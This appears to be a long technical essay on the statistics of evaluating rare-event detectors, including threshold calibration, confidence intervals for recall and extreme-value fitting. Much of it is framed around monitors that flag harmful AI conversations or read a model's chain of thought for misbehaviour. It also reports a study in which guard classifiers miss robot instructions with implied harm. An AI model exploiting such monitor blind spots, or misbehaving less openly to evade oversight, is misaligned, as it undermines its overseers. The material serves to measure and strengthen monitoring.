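The earlier table kept recall fixed as tornadoes became rarer. In weather forecasting, events often become rarer because the forecaster studies more extreme ones, such as 20 mm of rain instead of 5 mm. Recall usually falls as events become more extreme, so even the Peirce score tends to zero.

*The extreme dependency score* (Stephenson, Casati and colleagues, 2008) models this by assuming that recall falls as a power of the base rate π, while the number of warnings stays proportional to the number of events. If recall equals π^0.25 and the forecaster issues exactly as many warnings as there are events, then precision and F1 both equal recall, and the Peirce score, the Heidke score and MCC equal one another.

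| Base rate | Recall and F1 | CSI | Peirce, Heidke and MCC | Extremal dependence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

Issuing the same number of warnings at random would give a recall equal to the base rate. In the bottom row, the forecaster's recall is about 32,000 times that, but all the standard scores are below 0.04. Stephenson and colleagues warn that such scores give the misleading impression that nobody can forecast rare events skilfully.

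### The extremal dependence index

The index in the last column comes from Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*. It measures how quickly recall falls as events become rarer, instead of how far it has fallen. Writing H for recall and F for the false-alarm rate,

EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H).

EDI is 0 for random warnings and cannot exceed 1. It takes the same value everywhere on a power-law ROC curve. If H = F^γ, then ln H = γ ln F, and

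EDI = (ln F − γ ln F) / (ln F + γ ln F) = (1 − γ) / (1 + γ).

In the table, F is close to the base rate, so H is close to F^0.25 and EDI approaches 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6. For Finley's forecasts, ln F is −3.64 and ln H is −0.60, which gives an EDI of 0.717 and a γ of 0.16.

The area under the curve H = F^γ is 1 / (1 + γ), so 2 × AUC − 1 equals (1 − γ) / (1 + γ), which is EDI. EDI therefore summarizes a whole ROC curve estimated from a single measured threshold. The estimate assumes that the curve through that point is a power law, and it is only as accurate as that assumption.

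Ferro and Stephenson tested EDI on 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, recall and the false-alarm rate fell towards zero and the odds ratio rose towards infinity, while EDI settled near two thirds.

EDI improves on the earlier extreme dependency score of Stephenson and colleagues, which uses the base rate where EDI uses F. The earlier score ignores false alarms, so a forecaster could get a perfect 1 by always warning. It also changes with the base rate even when recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. In an invented example with a recall of 0.55 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, raising the base rate from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the earlier score from 0.59 to 0.34, while EDI stays at 0.67.

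The symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI) adds terms for the other two cells of the table:

SEDI = [ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)] / [ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)].

The numerator is minus the logarithm of the odds ratio, so SEDI is a log odds ratio rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Finley's forecasts have a SEDI of 0.753. Swapping the labels "tornado" and "no tornado" leaves SEDI unchanged but usually changes EDI. Ferro and Stephenson see no general reason to require this symmetry, and suggest choosing the index whose lines of equal value better match the shape of the detector's ROC curve.

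### Conditions and objections

Ferro and Stephenson recommend both indices only after recalibration, which means moving the threshold until the number of alarms equals the number of events. Finley's EDI doesn't meet this condition, because he warned about twice as often as tornadoes occurred and his yes-or-no forecasts have no threshold to move. In the running example, the monitor would have to flag exactly 100 conversations a day. The indices would then measure how well it could do at that threshold, but a team that allows 200 false alarms would use a looser one.

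An operator can sometimes raise the index by moving the threshold, without recalibration. The next table uses two detectors from earlier sections, each with an AUC of 0.80.

| False-alarm rate | EDI, power law with γ = 0.25 | EDI, two normals | SEDI, two normals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 1% | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 0.1% | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.01% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

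The operator of the detector with normal scores could raise its EDI from 0.28 to 0.70 by flagging half of all harmless cases. EDI is also slightly higher at the running example's original threshold than at the strict one (0.91 versus 0.89), although the original threshold produces 50 times as many false alarms.

A more basic limitation is that, as events become very rare, EDI approaches a value that depends only on the power γ. If one detector finds half as many harmful cases as another at every low false-alarm rate, each index still approaches the same limit for both detectors. Ferro and Stephenson acknowledge that this constant factor may also matter.

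Empty cells in the table can also make these scores misleading or undefined. A detector with perfect recall has an EDI of 1 even if it flags half of all harmless cases, and one with no false alarms has no EDI because the logarithm of zero is undefined. SEDI is undefined if any cell is empty. With only a handful of harmful test cases, a detector can easily find all of them or none, which leaves a cell empty.

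The argument for these indices also depends on why events are rare. Stephenson and colleagues say that nobody has documented a weather forecasting system whose recall stays above some fixed level as events become rarer. A conversation monitor's base rate, however, often changes when the mix of users changes, without harmful conversations becoming harder to recognize. Recall then need not fall, and recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is easier to interpret than EDI. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, find no consensus on how to assess forecasts of rare, severe events, even for natural hazards such as avalanches and tornadoes.

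### Four measures and their random baselines

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what random guessing would score. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) generated random predictions for test sets in which anomalies made up between 1% and 99% of cases. It calculated AUC, F1, MCC and the area under the precision-recall curve, with 100 repetitions for each share of anomalies.

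Random predictions averaged about 0.5 on both AUC and MCC, whatever the share of anomalies. Hermary and colleagues rescale MCC to run from 0 to 1, so their 0.5 corresponds to 0 on the usual scale. The area under the precision-recall curve followed the share of anomalies, so random predictions can score 0.90 on one common image test where 90% of cases are anomalies. F1 was below 0.1 when 5% of cases were anomalies and rose to about 0.70 when nearly all were.

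The baseline for F1 also depends on how many cases the guesser flags. Someone who flags a share q of cases at random has a precision equal to the base rate π and a recall of q, so F1 is 2πq / (π + q). At a base rate of 5%, flagging half of all cases gives 0.09, and flagging 5% gives 0.05. Flagging everything gives the highest F1 of any random strategy, 2π / (1 + π), which is 0.095 at a base rate of 5% and 0.95 at a base rate of 90%.

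AUC varied most between runs. Among the runs that beat the average, it was up to 0.25 higher on average, so a detector that guesses at random could appear to have an AUC of 0.75 by luck. With a single anomaly in the test, a random guesser's AUC is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which would give the same average excess of 0.25, so the variation probably comes from having very few cases of the rarer class. F1 and MCC typically varied by less than 0.05, though rescaling MCC halves its variation.

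Hermary and colleagues also compared the four measures over all combinations of recall and false-alarm rate, using the anomaly shares of ten test sets. The measures agreed closely where anomalies made up 10% to 28% of cases. They agreed less where anomalies made up less than 6%, and F1 and AUC agreed least. The comparison weights every combination equally, so nine tenths of it concerns false-alarm rates above 10%, which few operators of rare-event detectors could use.

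The disagreement can be large even for a detector that looks good. Anomalies make up 0.19% of the UCR archive of time series, one of the ten test sets. At that share, a yes-or-no detector with a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has an AUC of 0.95, an F1 of 0.07 and an MCC of 0.18. That MCC becomes 0.59 on Hermary and colleagues' scale, so comparing published MCC values requires checking which scale each paper uses.

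### Measuring how easily a model can be monitored

AI developers also use single-threshold scores to compare the models being monitored. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before answering, and a monitor can read it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Guan, Wang, Carroll and colleagues, asks how well this works for different models. *CoT monitorability*, a blog post about the paper, explains why it prefers the g-mean to F1:

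g-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)).

Taking the square root doesn't change the order of results, so the plain product ranks models in the same way.

The post describes five hypothetical models that differ only in how often they misbehave. On each one, the monitor has a recall of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If a model misbehaves 90% of the time, F1 is 0.99. If it misbehaves 1% of the time, half the alarms are false and F1 is 0.66. (The post gives 0.33, but the correct value from its formula is 0.66.) Someone comparing F1 scores would conclude that the best-behaved model was the hardest to monitor. The g-mean is 0.99 for all five models.

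This independence is a drawback when false alarms matter. Suppose a monitor keeps a recall of 0.8 and cuts its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%. The product of recall and one minus the false-alarm rate rises only from 0.792 to 0.799, and the g-mean rises only from 0.890 to 0.894. In the running example, the same change would cut false alarms from about 10,000 a day to 1,000 and raise precision from 0.8% to 7.4%.

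The post gives another example of this weakness. A monitor with a recall of 0.64 and no false alarms has the same g-mean as one with a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 20%. In the post, the problem is that the first monitor misses 36% of misbehaviour. On the running example's traffic, the second would raise 200,000 false alarms a day.

Like the Peirce score, the g-mean favours loose thresholds. For the detector with two normal distributions and an AUC of 0.80, both scores are highest at a false-alarm rate of 28%.

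The g-mean therefore suits research that compares models, or kinds of reasoning, when the models misbehave at different rates and nobody has to review the alarms. It is a poor way to choose a monitor for rare misbehaviour. Like the g-mean, recall at a false-alarm rate the operator can handle does not depend on how often a model misbehaves. Either measure can still change if a model that misbehaves less often also misbehaves less openly.

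## Setting the threshold from harmless cases

An operator who has chosen a maximum false-alarm rate can sort several thousand harmless scores and place the threshold near the top. The top scores vary from sample to sample, so the operator has to work out how far up the list to place the threshold to stay within that rate on new traffic with, say, 95% confidence.

### Choosing a rank

Suppose the operator has m independent harmless calibration scores and sets the threshold at the r-th largest. A new case raises an alarm only if it scores strictly above the threshold. The true false-alarm rate is the share of all harmless cases, seen and unseen, that score above it. This rate is unknown, but we can calculate the chance that it exceeds a limit α.

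Mark the score that exactly a share α of all harmless cases exceed. The true rate is above α only if the threshold lies below this mark, which happens when fewer than r of the calibration scores lie above it. Each calibration score lies above the mark with probability α, so

chance that the true rate exceeds α = P(Binomial(m, α) ≤ r − 1).

Equivalently, the true rate follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, whose mean is r / (m + 1). For any continuous score distribution, the share of all harmless cases that score above a randomly drawn harmless case is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The true rate is the r-th smallest of m such independent shares, which has this Beta distribution.

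The operator chooses the limit α and a tolerated chance of failure δ, then takes the largest r for which the formula gives at most δ. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) uses this rule in a general method for Neyman-Pearson classification, which seeks the highest recall under a cap on false alarms. The method trains a detector on one part of the data, scores harmless cases held out from training, and picks the threshold by rank. It works with any detector that produces a score.

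The obvious alternative is to use the lowest threshold that keeps the measured rate within the limit. Tong and colleagues tried this on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with about 500 harmless cases and a limit of 5%. The true rate was within the limit in only about half of them, and cross-validation did no better. With the rank rule and δ = 5%, the true rate was within the limit in at least 95% of the data sets.

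### How many harmless cases it takes

The highest threshold this rule can choose is the top calibration score, with r = 1. The true rate then exceeds α only if all m scores fall below the mark, which has probability (1 − α)^m. Keeping this at or below δ requires

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

| False-alarm limit | Harmless cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
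| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A good approximation is 3 divided by the limit. The running example's budget of 200 false alarms a day, or 0.02%, needs 14,978 harmless conversations. (Tong and colleagues give 45 cases for a 10% limit at 95% confidence and 29 for a 5% limit at 90%, but their formula gives these two numbers the other way round.)

A detector calibrated on the minimum number of harmless cases will usually be much stricter than it has to be. With 299 cases and a limit of 1%, the actual false-positive rate averages only 0.33%, and the operator loses any recall that a lower threshold within the limit would have added. With more cases, the threshold can be set at a lower-ranked score, which brings the average rate closer to the limit.

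| Harmless cases | Rank of the threshold | Average true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1st | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 5th | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 84th | 0.84% |

Only the held-out harmless cases count towards these totals. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains that the guarantee holds for any amount of training data, which affects only how well the detector finds harmful cases.

Harmful cases mislabelled as harmless don't push false alarms over the limit. But if one of them has the highest score and the operator sets the threshold there, the monitor will miss every harmful conversation that scores lower. This is another reason to read the highest-scoring cases before setting the threshold.

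### A guarantee that holds on average

Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise and needs fewer cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to keep the expected value of a loss below a limit, provided that the loss never rises as the detector's setting becomes more cautious. For false alarms, the condition reduces to

r / (m + 1) ≤ α.

A new harmless score is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places when ranked with the m calibration scores, so it exceeds the r-th largest of them with probability r / (m + 1). For the four limits in the first table, the smallest usable samples are 19, 99, 999 and 9,999 cases, about a third of the sample sizes listed there.

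This probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). An operator who calibrates once has only one set, which may be unrepresentative. The next table compares the rules for 10,000 harmless cases and a limit of 0.1%.

| Rule | Threshold | Average true rate | Chance of exceeding 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate within the limit | 11th highest | 0.11% | 58% |
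| Conformal risk control | 10th highest | 0.10% | 46% |
| Neyman-Pearson, 95% confidence | 5th highest | 0.05% | 3% |

The result of a single calibration can differ from the average, as one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' experiments shows. They set a 10% cap on the share of tumour pixels that an image model misses, and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. The measured miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results are roughly normal, nearly half of the splits exceeded the cap, though some of that spread comes from the limited number of test images.

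Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared the two kinds of guarantee on monitors that read a language model's output as it appears. Under each guarantee, the monitors stayed within its limit on false alarms. On mathematics problems, monitors with the average guarantee caught more wrong answers because their threshold was looser. They suggest the stricter guarantee when a single violation would be serious and there are enough calibration cases.

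The average guarantee makes sense for an operator who recalibrates often, since weeks above the limit and weeks below it average out. The 95% guarantee is more appropriate for a monitor that will run for a year on one threshold. But it requires independent cases, as Gao points out, whereas conformal risk control requires only that the order of the cases carries no information.

*Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) sets thresholds for detectors that repeatedly check a text as it grows, so the relevant score is the text's highest. The threshold is the 250th highest of 4,999 simulated maxima, which gives an average false-alarm rate of exactly 5% (250 / 5,000). The measured rates on harmless texts ranged from 3.0% to 6.0% across 12 combinations of detector and text source.

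### What heavy tails change

The guarantee depends only on ranks, so it also holds for heavy-tailed scores. Heavy tails do affect the value of the threshold. Suppose the operator has 2,995 harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score. In nine out of ten such samples, the true false-alarm rate will lie between 0.0017% and 0.1%, whatever the distribution. With heavy-tailed scores, the thresholds that produce those two rates are very different.

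| Harmless scores | Threshold in nine samples out of ten |
|---|---|
| Standard normal | 3.1 to 4.1 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 6.9 to 11.0 |
| Share above x is 1/x² | 32 to 242 |

Two teams could follow the same procedure on the same heavy-tailed traffic and get thresholds of 40 and 200 without either making a mistake. Averaging such thresholds works poorly because the largest one dominates. More data greatly reduces this variation. With 30,000 harmless cases and the same 0.1% limit, the operator can use the 21st-highest score, and the range in the last row shrinks to 32–46.

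Adding a safety margin to the threshold removes few false alarms when the scores have a heavy tail, because the tail thins out slowly. Raising a threshold of 3.5 by 10% removes about 75% of false alarms if the scores are standard normal, but only 17% if the share of scores above x is 1/x².

How much recall varies between samples depends on the tail exponent γ. The false-alarm rates above span a factor of 58, so recall varies by a factor of 2.8 if γ is 0.25 and by a factor of 58 if γ is 1.

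### Extrapolating beyond the highest scores

An operator with 10,000 harmless cases can't certify a false-alarm rate of 0.01% by ranking their scores. The operator can instead fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed a high cutoff. *Anomaly detection using surprisals* (2026) proves that, under weak conditions, this approximation works for surprisals, which measure how improbable a case is.

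The distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ. A positive ξ means a power-law tail, with ξ equal to one divided by the slope that the Hill estimator measures. A ξ of zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means that scores can't exceed some maximum. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose u and record p, the share of harmless scores above it.
2. Subtract u from each of those scores.
3. Fit σ and ξ to the differences, usually by maximum likelihood.
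4. For a target rate F, set the threshold at t = u + (σ/ξ) × [(F/p)^(−ξ) − 1], or at u + σ ln(p/F) if ξ is zero.

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 scores exceed 5, so p is 2%, and the fit gives σ = 2 and ξ = 0.25. For a rate of 0.01%, F/p is 0.005 and the threshold is 5 + 8 × 2.76 = 27.1. For a rate of 0.001%, the threshold is 50.5. An exponential tail with the same scale would give thresholds of 15.6 and 20.2.

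With k scores above the cutoff, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ) / √k, or 0.09 here, so a true shape of 0.42 is just about compatible with the data. If the shape were 0.42 and the scale still 2, the threshold of 27.1 would have a false-alarm rate of 0.033%, three times the target. The threshold of 50.5 would have a rate seven times its target, because errors in the shape matter more the further the operator extrapolates.

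*Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) explains that a high cutoff leaves few scores to fit, while a low one includes scores that don't yet follow the limiting shape. *ExGAN* (2020) gives the 95th percentile as a common choice. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) uses the 98th and requires at least 30 scores above it, but its target rate is 1%, so it hardly extrapolates. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that the method can in principle reach rates below 1/n with n cases, but tests it only at 1% and 0.1%.

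### How a bad fit shows

*Calibration of the Pareto and related distributions* (2019) explains that raising the cutoff leaves the shape ξ unchanged if the tail has the assumed form. The scale does change. In the example, moving the cutoff from 5 to 10 should give a shape of about 0.25 again and a scale of 2 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.25. If the shape keeps drifting as the cutoff rises, that is a sign that the fit can't support extrapolation. The operator can also test the fitted curve on fresh harmless cases, using a false-alarm rate high enough to measure by counting, such as 0.1%.

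In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) extrapolated much further than the example above. Khosla's detector looks for hardware faults in matrix multiplication by computing the same checksum in two ways. Rounding makes the two results differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the detector needs a threshold for the difference. Khosla wanted at most one false alarm in a million multiplications. Each multiplication has 4,096 rows that can raise an alarm, so the limit per row is about 2.4 in 10 billion. Khosla fitted the tail to about 80 million differences from healthy rows and got a threshold of 3.14 millionths.

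Before looking at the tail, Khosla committed to fitting it above three different cutoffs and distrusting the result if the resulting thresholds differed by more than a factor of two. Setting a rule in advance is good practice, but this one is too lenient for these scores. The published percentiles show that raising the threshold by 28%, from 1.39 to 1.78 millionths, cuts the false-alarm rate per row from 1% to 0.1%. Thresholds that differ by a factor of two could therefore imply very different false-alarm rates, so comparing the rates would be better.

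Khosla's figures also suggest that the threshold is too low. In a run of 2,000 healthy multiplications, the largest difference was 3.25 millionths, above the threshold. If the false-alarm rate were one in a million, the chance of seeing any in 2,000 would be 0.2%. The percentiles closely match those of a normal distribution with the signs removed. If that match continued into the far tail, the true false-alarm rate would be about 2 in 100,000, and the threshold for one in a million would be about 3.4 millionths.

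*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) treats this kind of threshold as a fitted setting, not a certified guarantee. That seems right. An operator who can collect 30,000 harmless cases has little reason to extrapolate to 0.01%.

### Ties and invalid scores

Raising an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold keeps the rank rule valid when scores are tied, but may produce very few alarms. Suppose a monitor grades 1,000 harmless conversations from 0 to 10 and gives 12 of them a 10. The rule for a 1% limit sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score, which is 10. No grade is higher, so the monitor never raises an alarm. If the operator changes the code to flag every 10, the measured rate is 1.2% and the 95% upper bound is about 1.9%. Without a finer score, the operator has to flag a random fraction of the 10s. Li and Yu calculate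 this fraction by subtracting the share of cases above the tied score from the target rate, then dividing the result by the share tied at that score.

Non-finite scores, such as infinity or NaN, need their own rule. Khosla's first analysis counted a non-finite difference as no alarm, even though it is a clear sign of a fault. This mistake lowered the measured detection rate in 10 of 15 test conditions, by up to 14 percentage points.

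### Cases that are not independent

Suppose the calibration set has 3,000 harmless messages from 60 conversations. If all messages in a conversation had the same score, the highest of the 3,000 scores would be the highest of just 60 distinct draws. The operator would think the threshold supports a limit of 0.1%, when it supports one of 5%. Real messages are less alike than that, so the limit it supports is somewhere between the two. Counting one score per alarm unit avoids the problem as long as the units are independent.

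For this reason, Gao counts task templates instead of individual attempts. One benchmark had only 23 harmless templates, and even a 10% limit requires 29. Gao therefore set no threshold for the monitor on that benchmark and does not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

Dependence between scores also affects tail fits. *DANTE* (2026), on unusual signals in gravitational-wave detectors, compares every recording segment from one detector with every segment from another. This gives 36,941 scores above the cutoff, but each segment contributes to many of them, so the effective sample size is only about 608. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.0044 for the tail's shape parameter. Correcting for the smaller effective sample would make that error nearly eight times as large.

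An operator can check for clustering by counting high scores in each unit. Khosla counted the rows above the 99th percentile in each multiplication and found a mean of 40.4 and a variance of 39.9, almost exactly what independent rows would give. Clustering would have raised the variance. Khosla acknowledges that the check gives little information about the far tail.

### Using the calibration cases twice

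The guarantee assumes that the operator fixed the detector before looking at the calibration scores. A detector often learns to give its training cases low scores, so a threshold set on those cases will be too low for new ones. Thresholds chosen on the test set have a similar problem, described earlier.

Trying several detectors on one calibration set also weakens the guarantee. If an evaluator calibrates 20 detectors at 95% confidence and keeps the one with the highest recall, its recall may be high because its threshold was set too low by chance. Dividing δ by 20 makes the guarantee hold for all 20 at once, but raises the minimum sample for a 1% limit from 299 to 597. Similarly, an operator who recalibrates every week at 95% confidence should expect to exceed the limit in up to two or three weeks a year.

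### When the harmless cases change

No amount of calibration data protects a threshold against later changes in harmless traffic. If the traffic has not changed, the number of alarms among n new harmless cases follows a beta-binomial distribution, which accounts for both uncertainty in the threshold and random variation in the new sample. Gao set one threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 harmless scores, and 14 of 75 new harmless cases exceeded it. If harmless traffic had not changed, 14 or more alarms would occur about once in 570 tries.

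Once a monitor is deployed, its total number of alarms is an even simpler signal, because it is an upper limit on the number of false alarms. If the monitor in the running example goes from 250 alarms a day to 900, either harmless traffic has changed or harmful conversations have become far more common, and reading a few dozen alarms will show which.

The spacecraft-telemetry method refits its threshold for every time window and limits each change to 5%. The threshold can then follow gradual changes in normal behaviour, but a slow increase in harmful cases could raise it too. *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* adapts Neyman–Pearson classification to medical data that change in this way.

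### Robot instructions

Small samples and changed traffic both occur in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026), a study of robots that follow spoken-style instructions and cannot refuse them. Karne and Balaji added harmful reasons to five kitchen tasks, for example telling the robot to put cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog ill. They phrased each of the 51 reasons in three ways, with the harm implied, stated as fact or announced outright, and wrote a harmless version for comparison.

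Karne and Balaji aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1% in one set of their monitors, which were probes on the models' internal activations. They held out one task at a time and set the threshold on harmless instructions from the others. That left only 40 to 47 harmless cases, so each threshold was set at the highest score among them. Even if those cases were independent, the true false-alarm rate would have a more than 60% chance of exceeding 1%, and the lowest upper limit the cases could support at 95% confidence is between 6% and 7%. For one model, the threshold was 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it flagged six of the ten harmless instructions for the held-out task. Karne and Balaji describe the probe results as indicative only.

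Another monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, had plenty of calibration cases, but its scores bunched so close to 1 that its threshold was within a hundred-millionth of 1. Random variation between runs could therefore change a verdict. Under one of two written policies, 11 of the 51 openly harmful instructions raised an alarm in only one or two of three runs.

The study also tested three text classifiers, with each threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts. This sample is large enough for a 1% limit, but robot instructions are a different kind of text. The classifiers flagged none of the harmless robot instructions, and one of them, WildGuard, missed all the instructions with implied harm. When Karne and Balaji reset WildGuard's threshold to flag one of 71 harmless robot instructions, it caught 33% of the instructions with implied harm. The original threshold was far too strict for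 robot instructions, but a check for excess false alarms would not find this error because there were no false alarms.

The new thresholds were set from the right kind of harmless cases, but too few of them. One false alarm in 71 is a rate of 1.4%, but the true rate could be as high as 6.5% at 95% confidence. To see how much the results depended on these 71 instructions, Karne and Balaji resampled them along with the harmful reasons. With Qwen3Guard, another of the classifiers, the robot carried out the task without an alarm in 85% of runs where the instruction stated the harm as fact. The 95% interval ran from 5% to 98%.

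## Estimating recall and precision from few labelled harmful cases

The small number of harmful test cases usually limits how well an evaluator can measure recall, since harmless ones are plentiful. If a monitor catches 2 of 38 harmful cases, its measured recall is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 18%.

### Exact intervals for recall

That range is an exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval. Its lower end is the recall at which a monitor would have a 2.5% chance of catching 2 or more of the 38, and its upper end is the recall at which it would have a 2.5% chance of catching 2 or fewer. For k hits among n harmful cases, the ends are the 2.5% point of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution and the 97.5% point of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. If k is 0, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). Gao's monitor caught none of its 38 harmful cases on AgentDojo, so its recall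 there could be as high as 9%.

Many evaluators use a simpler interval, the measured recall plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent cases is roughly normally distributed. Others use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test set with replacement, recalculates recall each time, and takes the middle 95% of the values. The next table compares these with the exact interval and the Wilson interval, which also uses the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate value of the true recall.

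| Method | 0 of 38 caught | 2 of 38 caught | 80 of 100 caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −2% to 12% | 72% to 88% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 13% | 72% to 88% |
| Wilson | 0% to 9% | 1.5% to 17% | 71% to 87% |
| Exact | 0% to 9% | 0.6% to 18% | 71% to 87% |

The bootstrap fails in the first column because it only resamples cases already in the test set, so if the test set contains no hits, neither does any resample. Suppose a monitor's true recall is 5%. About 14% of test sets with 38 harmful cases would contain no hits, and the bootstrap would give a recall of exactly zero for each.

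*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measured how often such intervals contain the true value in simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap also fell short. Wilson intervals came close to 95%, as did Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior on accuracy. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson intervals for yes-or-no results. Exact intervals are usually a little too wide, but they contain the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is, so they are safer for claiming that recall exceeds some minimum.

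All these intervals assume independent cases. Suppose the 38 cases were rewordings of 8 original requests, and the monitor always caught or missed every version of a request together. If it caught none, the result would effectively be 0 out of 8, and the upper limit on recall would be 37% instead of 9%. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for such clusters, which enlarges the standard error, still gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests.

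The bootstrap has a further weakness when the evaluator resamples harmless cases to reset the threshold. If the threshold is the highest harmless score, about 63% of resamples contain that score and so have the same threshold, and none can have a higher one. Resampling is useful when dozens of harmless cases lie above the threshold. When only a few do, it is better to fix the threshold on separate calibration cases and calculate an exact interval for recall at that threshold.

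### Intervals for precision and F1

Precision is the share of alarms that are harmful, so the same methods apply if reviewers read a random sample of alarms. If they read 100 of 1,000 alarms and 30 are harmful, precision is 0.30, with an exact interval from 0.21 to 0.40. If the alarms come from a test set with a different base rate, the evaluator has to convert the estimate and both ends of the interval.

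F1 isn't a simple share, because its denominator also varies between samples. Bowyer and colleagues derive an approximate standard error:

√[F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1) / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)].

For Finley's tornado forecasts, whose F1 was 0.37, the standard error is 0.05 and the interval runs from 0.27 to 0.47. Intervals calculated this way are too narrow in small samples, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian alternative. It adds one to each cell of the table of outcomes, draws several thousand possible sets of true proportions from the Dirichlet distribution with those counts as its parameters, and calculates F1 for each set. Both methods assume that the test set is a random sample of cases. If a developer collected the harmful cases separately, F1 depends on the base rate the developer chose.

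### Comparing two detectors on the same cases

Suppose monitor A catches 12 of 38 harmful cases and monitor B catches 6, at the same false-alarm rate. The exact confidence intervals for their recall, 17.5% to 49% and 6% to 31%, overlap considerably. But if both monitors scored the same cases, the evaluator can learn more from the cases where they disagree than from comparing the intervals.

If monitors A and B had equal recall, each harmful case that only one of them caught would be equally likely to have been caught by A or by B. Suppose A caught everything B caught and 6 more cases. The chance that all 6 were caught by the same monitor would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, so this is fairly good evidence that A is better. Now suppose they caught only one case in common, with A alone catching 11 and B alone catching 5. Equal recall would produce a split at least this uneven 21% of the time,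 so the evidence is weak, even though each monitor's measured recall is the same as before.

The exact version of McNemar's test can't reach the usual 5% level with fewer than six disagreements between two detectors, even if the same detector is right every time. Evaluators should therefore publish results for each case, or at least how many cases each detector caught that the other missed.

When only the totals are available, Bowyer and colleagues suggest drawing possible recalls for each detector from Beta(1 + hits, 1 + misses) and counting how often one detector's recall exceeds the other's. With 12 hits for A and 6 for the other detector, this gives about a 94% chance that A has the higher recall. The calculation treats the two sets of results as independent, which usually understates the evidence for a difference when the same cases are easy or hard for both detectors.

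### Harmful cases that raised no alarm

Reviewers learn a deployed monitor's precision by reading its alarms. They can't learn its recall this way, because recall depends on how many of the cases that raised no alarm are harmful, and nobody reads those cases.

Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of a million conversations and reviewers find that 300 of them are harmful. They then read a random 5,000 of the 999,000 unflagged conversations and find one that is harmful. Each conversation in the sample stands for about 200, so the monitor probably missed about 200 harmful conversations. The estimated recall is 300 / (300 + 200) = 0.60.

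For one harmful case found in 5,000 conversations, the exact interval is about 0.025 to 5.6 cases. Multiplying by 200 gives between 5 and 1,113 missed conversations, so recall could be between 0.21 and 0.98. Reading ten times as many conversations and finding ten harmful ones would narrow this to between 0.45 and 0.76.

If the monitor had really missed 200, there would be a 37% chance that the sample contained none of them, making recall look perfect. Lawyers searching for documents relevant to a case have the same difficulty. Webber (2012) points out in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that people who evaluate their own searches have a perverse incentive to take small samples, which are less likely to turn up a missed document.

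The estimate is also too high on average. In Webber's example, a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, and assessors read 100 documents from the search results and 100 from the rest. The true recall is 0.25, but the estimates average 0.31. In the monitor example, the estimates would average about 0.69 if the true recall were 0.60. This happens because the number of missed cases is in the denominator of recall, so finding one too few missed cases in the sample raises the estimate more than finding one too many lowers it.

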